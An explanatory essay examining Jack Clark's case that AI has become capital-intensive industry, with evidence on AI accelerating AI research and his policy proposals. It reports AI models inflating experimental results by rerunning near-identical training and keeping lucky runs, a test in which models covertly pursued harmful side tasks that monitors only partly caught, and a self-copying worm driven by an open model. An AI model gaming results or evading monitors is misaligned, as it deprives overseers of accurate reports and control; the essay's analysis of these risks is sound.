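The rule also assumes that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models produced opposite results. In one, labour could readily replace compute. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold back even a very large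 number of automated researchers. Past data can't yet settle the question, and no company in the sample had anything close to a fully automated research staff.

### Has AI sped up research so far?

The best direct evidence comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

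According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". This fits Clark's account of AI as a tireless assistant better than it fits his forecast. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for the argument about compute.

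METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a smaller experiment, also found a speed-up. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The task had a fixed goal and a clear score, so it tested help with engineering more than help with choosing what to study.

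By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's long-run trend, and DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment. This is a strong example of the progress through inputs that Clark describes. The following month, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. The October findings deserve more weight because they included measurements, although the lab might have fallen below its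 trend without AI's help.

None of these findings shows whether AI can invent a worthwhile method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers gave two AI models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026), though Owen and Bye's summary treats this as no improvement.

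Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. This matters for automation because people then have to check everything. It is only one technique, and the researchers noted that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

The agents struggled both to come up with the idea and to execute it. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of its result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. In his essay, by contrast, Clark treats execution as the part that AI has nearly mastered and creativity as the open question.

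Clark's claim therefore holds up best as a description of how people and companies now make progress. They find better methods largely by running many expensive, mostly unglamorous experiments, and the data-centre spending behind the capital claim pays for these as well as for training runs. An occasional idea like the transformer changes which experiments are worth running. The stronger version of the claim, that bigger training runs explain most of the recent gains, doesn't fit Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models. Clark's further claim that AI can soon carry on this work alone is still a forecast.

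## What policies does Clark draw from the argument?

If building AI takes as much capital as Clark thinks, governments need their own computers and experts, and they need to measure AI themselves instead of relying on companies' claims. Clark reached both conclusions by 2023. His later proposals, on slowing AI down and overseeing research that AI does by itself, depend on further premises about danger and automation, which someone could reject while still accepting his whole argument about industrialization.

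### Hard power in private hands

In issue 321, which compared GPT-4 to a refinery, Clark wrote that the ability to train large, capital-intensive models amounts to political "hard power", because models carry political ideologies of their own and can make economies and organisations more efficient. He was perplexed that governments were standing by while a few companies gained this power. He argued that, historically, hard power that develops outside government leads to either messy revolution or "a wild overreaction by the state".

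The cost of training explains why so few companies have such models, but it doesn't explain why the models give those companies power. Cruise ships are also expensive, and people don't expect cruise lines to rival governments. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that models will change how people work and what they believe.

The history is mixed as well. The East India Company had its own army, and the British Crown took over its rule of India in 1858 after a rebellion, so it fits both of Clark's outcomes. Standard Oil is closer to his refinery comparison but fits neither outcome, because the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911 under a law Congress had passed 21 years earlier.

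Clark found remedies in the blog post by James Phillips, the former adviser who had compared Britain's chips with OpenAI's. Phillips wanted Britain to take three steps:

1. Buy a national AI supercomputer comparable to those of the leading US labs.
2. Set up an advisory group of people with frontier experience, rather than established academics, to choose the projects that run on it.
3. Build an elite public laboratory under a leader with technical and entrepreneurial skill.

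Clark called these steps sensible and thought any country could take them. Only the supercomputer follows directly from the claim about capital, since the other two steps are about skill. Phillips also thought the current path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human mental work, was inherently unsafe. A public lab at the frontier wouldn't obviously make that path safer, because it could become another competitor.

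In *Import AI 325* (17 April 2023), Clark discussed an essay by Hannes Bajohr about language models' effect on democracy. Bajohr feared that people would increasingly form their political opinions through these models. A few companies, accountable only to their shareholders, would then decide what social vision the models expressed. Bajohr wanted the models under public control. Clark agreed that models magnify their creators' values.

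The same issue contains some evidence against this worry. The software company Databricks had released Dolly 2.0, a free model tuned on 15,000 examples written by its employees. If a company outside the leading labs can give away a model with different values, the leading labs don't control every political voice. But Databricks didn't expect Dolly to match the best models, and that may matter. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, described tests in which stronger models systematically got better terms when they negotiated with weaker ones, and people on the losing side didn't notice the imbalance.

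### Who measures AI?

Clark's measurement proposal is older than the hard-power argument. By May 2021 he had spent a year and a half co-chairing a project at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to define and classify AI systems. In issue 251, he invited readers to comment on the project's draft, anonymously if they worked for a large technology company. He argued that even people who oppose all regulation should want some "public knowledge" of AI that companies don't entirely define.

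That August, Clark and Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, developed the idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that traditional policymaking is too slow for AI, so governments should invest in permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials could use the results to steer AI towards useful purposes and to spot dangerous capabilities or harmful products early. They suggested starting with pilot projects.

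In *Import AI 269* that autumn, Clark also advertised contracts with the AI Index to develop metrics for ethics and alignment (whether AI systems do what people intend). He told applicants that the results would directly influence policy.

Of Clark's policies, monitoring probably follows most directly from industrialization. Once AI is a mass product, there is something to measure, and when private companies own the leading systems, outsiders can't measure them without help. A government might want this information even if it doesn't fear catastrophe, for example to learn which jobs are changing or whether a product discriminates.

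### The price of each policy

By 2025 Clark was writing more about why governments find it hard to act on AI. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) imagined a senior policymaker already dealing with a war in Europe, possible inflation and terrorist plots. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells the policymaker that something like a god will arrive within two years and may kill everyone.

Every response has drawbacks. Export controls cost a large industry money and add to international tension. A new AI safety institute takes staff or funds from other causes. Voluntary commitments require negotiations with companies that have more people and better information, and legislation uses up political favours while businesses fight it or try to change it in their favour. If these measures work, the policymaker will have prevented or delayed a disaster that few people expected, with no way to prove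 it.

In this story, the reason to act is the risk of catastrophe, which is separate from industrialization. Industrialization mainly makes action harder, because AI attracts around $100 billion a year and the government can't easily control the important companies and infrastructure.

Seven months later, in issue 436, Clark recommended an essay by Peter Reinhardt, an entrepreneur whose two hardware startups, in carbon storage and lorry efficiency, had run into long regulatory delays. Reinhardt blamed the delays on incentives, because regulators suffer if they approve something harmful but gain nothing by approving something good. Clark wants more AI regulation than exists now, but he warned supporters of regulation against creating a "vetocracy", a system in which too many people can block things.

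This point applies to bureaucracy in general, but industrialization makes it more relevant to AI. Software companies seldom needed permits, but a company building a data centre does, and delay is expensive when billions of dollars' worth of chips sit idle without a grid connection. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar case using hair braiding, for which many US states require hundreds of hours of training. The example shows how rules can become stricter than a risk warrants, but the comparison with AI is limited because a bad braider can harm only one customer at a time.

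### Who gets the compute, and who gets the money?

In issue 455, the May 2026 essay on automated research, Clark moved the argument from companies that build AI to companies that use it. He expects a growing share of the economy to go to firms that employ few people and either own many computers or spend heavily on AI services. He calls this a "capital-heavy, human-light economy". This prediction follows from the claim about capital only if AI can also do most of the work. Factories in the first industrialization were capital-intensive too, but they needed large workforces, and workers could strike for a share of the proceeds. A company with hardly any staff wouldn't face that pressure.

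Clark expects questions about inequality and redistribution but doesn't propose a tax or transfer to deal with them. McCrory has gone further. In the most extreme scenario he described, as 赵 reports, labour's share of income falls by about 15 percentage points from 60%. He suggested that governments may have to tax consumption more if wages shrink, and compared a "token tax" on AI use to a carbon tax, as a way to discourage excessive automation. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.)

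Clark also doubts that markets will direct scarce compute to the uses that most benefit society. In *Import AI 467*, he explained why with a calculation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If an Nvidia H100 chip could do the work of a software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the current price. A university that now rents 100 chips for about $1.7 million a year would then need $25 million. Patel expects prices to fall again once robots can build chips cheaply. Until then, Phillips's national supercomputer would be one way to keep some compute from going to the highest bidder, though Clark doesn't suggest this in issue 455.

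### Brakes and restraint

Issue 467, from the summer of 2026, also covered "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by around 1,337 employees of the main Western AI labs, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

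Clark described this as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. The case for pacing rests on the premise about automation, since the signatories feared that AI research might accelerate beyond human control. The high costs of industrialization make delay harder to accept, because idle chips earn nothing, but they also limit the number of companies that have to agree, which probably makes a deal easier to reach.

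In 2026, Clark also called for a regulatory "brake pedal". That May, he had covered a related idea in *Import AI 456*, the Institute for Law & AI's "radical optionality". It means that governments should acquire the tools they might need in a crisis before they know whether they will use them. A year earlier, in *Import AI 421*, he had covered a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on the technical means of slowing or stopping AI. The institute's leaders think superhuman AI would kill everyone, but people can want the means to slow or stop AI without being that pessimistic.

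Some evidence supports the risk premise. In issue 481, Clark reported on a Scale AI test in which researchers instructed models to secretly pursue a harmful side task while helping to build a successor. The models achieved the hidden aim in 180 of 374 attempts. Monitors set to raise few false alarms caught between 56% and 81% of those. Because the models were following instructions, the test measured their ability rather than their inclination, but it suggests that companies can't yet rely on monitoring alone.

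Clark combined most of these ideas in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He said he had spent ten years advising governments to build electricity and data-centre capacity, and few had listened. He now wanted them to build laboratories, robots and scientific equipment as well. The world has about 10 million scientists, and he expects a billion or more virtual ones, which will need somewhere to test ideas. Countries that supply raw materials could build testing facilities and develop a scientific community around them.

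Clark asked the policymakers to speed up the path from laboratory to clinic, which extends the capital claim from computers to everything that works alongside them. The request follows from Amdahl's law, which Clark had borrowed from computing in issue 455. Under this law, the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a drug takes ten years to develop and laboratory discovery takes five of them, even instant discovery would only halve the total.

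In Anthropic's modelling, US output reaches $44 trillion in 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly. Output is now slightly over $30 trillion, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), so the economy would have to grow by about 10% a year. IMF staff were more cautious. They found that infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reported.

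Clark presented the lecture as a talk about sharing these gains, but he also said that the nations that build the supply chain will benefit most. A country that can't afford to build it would need some other way to get a share, and he didn't propose one.

The lecture also called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI and its makers, the strictest human oversight of biological research, and restraint in developing the technology. These follow from the risks of misuse and loss of control. They are in tension with the call to build, because a data centre meant for drug discovery can also train a more powerful model. Governments could combine building with restraint only if they knew what the data centres were doing, which brings Clark back to monitoring. There may be little time to set that up, since he also judged that month that AI capable of fully building its successor was more likely in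 2027 than in 2028.

### Does high cost make AI easier to govern?

High cost makes training easier to govern. A run on thousands of chips needs a building, a power supply and a chip seller, and officials can find all of them. Lawmakers can also base rules on the amount of compute used. In spring 2024 Clark compared two such thresholds: the EU's AI Act requires developers to report on general-purpose models trained with 10^25 operations, while the US reporting requirement began at 10^26. He estimated that the smaller run cost $7 million and the larger one $70 million. Neither is a giant budget, since Adept's $350 million would have paid for five of the larger runs.

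Better methods make compute thresholds less reliable, since a threshold can miss a highly capable model and catch a larger but weaker one. Most of the Claude models that Kaplan described would fall below the US threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

Control over chips is also imperfect. In issue 482, Clark covered AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for using AI to write more efficient code for Huawei's chips. He noted that it could narrow the gap that US export controls maintain between Huawei's chips and Western ones.

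Models that people can copy are even harder to control, as a prototype computer worm in issue 467 shows. The worm plans its attacks with a freely available language model, which fits on a single chip and runs on the machines the worm infects, so no company could stop it by withdrawing access. It found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in 53% of those cases and copied itself after 88% of those exploits, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Distributed training, if it ever reached the frontier, would weaken control over training as well. Clark pointed out in issue 409 that much AI policy assumes only a few organisations can gather enough compute.

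The other difficulty is the owners' influence. A regulator can easily find five companies, but each can send more lawyers and engineers to a meeting than the regulator can, and a government that wants their data centres may hesitate to offend them. On balance, high cost probably helps a government that acts early, while models are still in the data centre and before their owners become so important that the government can't refuse them.

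People who agree that AI companies may become too powerful can still disagree about what to do. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies reach valuations of $50 trillion. But as Robert Wiblin notes in introducing an interview with him, Ball is a prominent sceptic of regulation and thinks democratic governments should mostly react to problems.

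### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Clark published an essay that described AI as a real and mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine. He urged the public to make companies share data on jobs, child safety and misaligned systems. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that only large companies can afford.

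Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation. He said the company considered a single federal standard important and wanted to work with Sacks on one. Anthropic could also point to its support for SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the capital claim is right, the price of compute keeps far more startups away from the frontier than the cost of publishing a safety plan does.

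Clark has a great deal at stake. 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026) reports that Forbes estimated his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026. He gave the Bangkok lecture while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The offering raised about $81 billion in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. In his introduction to the lecture, Clark called himself both a narrator and an agent of AI's development, and said he was trying to be clear about his own culpability.

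Some of his proposals serve that interest more than others. More electricity and data centres would help Anthropic. Government monitoring would require some effort from the company and reduce its secrecy, and a public laboratory could become a rival. Pacing could hurt the company by delaying its products or help it by preserving its lead, depending on the details.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes nearly the opposite criticism of Anthropic's chief executive. It argues that his proposals are too timid for the danger he describes, which makes it easy to dismiss his warnings as an attempt to shape regulation in his favour. The same criticism could apply to Clark's earlier, milder proposals, but less so to a brake pedal.

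### What governments have done

Britain has done much of what Phillips recommended, though not necessarily because of him. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. That is more than five times as many as the whole public sector had when he wrote, but still far below the frontier. In June 2023 the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead a new AI taskforce. Clark had covered Hogarth's warning about a race to "God-like AI" in issue 325. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. It tests frontier models but doesn't build them, so it is closer to the monitoring Whittlestone and Clark proposed than to the laboratory Phillips wanted.

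President Trump revoked the order behind the 10^26 reporting rule in January 2025, but a new executive order in June 2026 set up a framework for labs to share models with the government. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* welcomes the framework as reasonable because it is voluntary. Since 2024, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource has let American academics use shared machines, which modestly widens access to scarce chips.

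The closest thing to a brake on AI came from an older law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. An interruption of less than three weeks is hardly the wild overreaction Clark predicted in 2023, but the US government had stopped a company from offering its best models even though the government had not built a comparable model itself.
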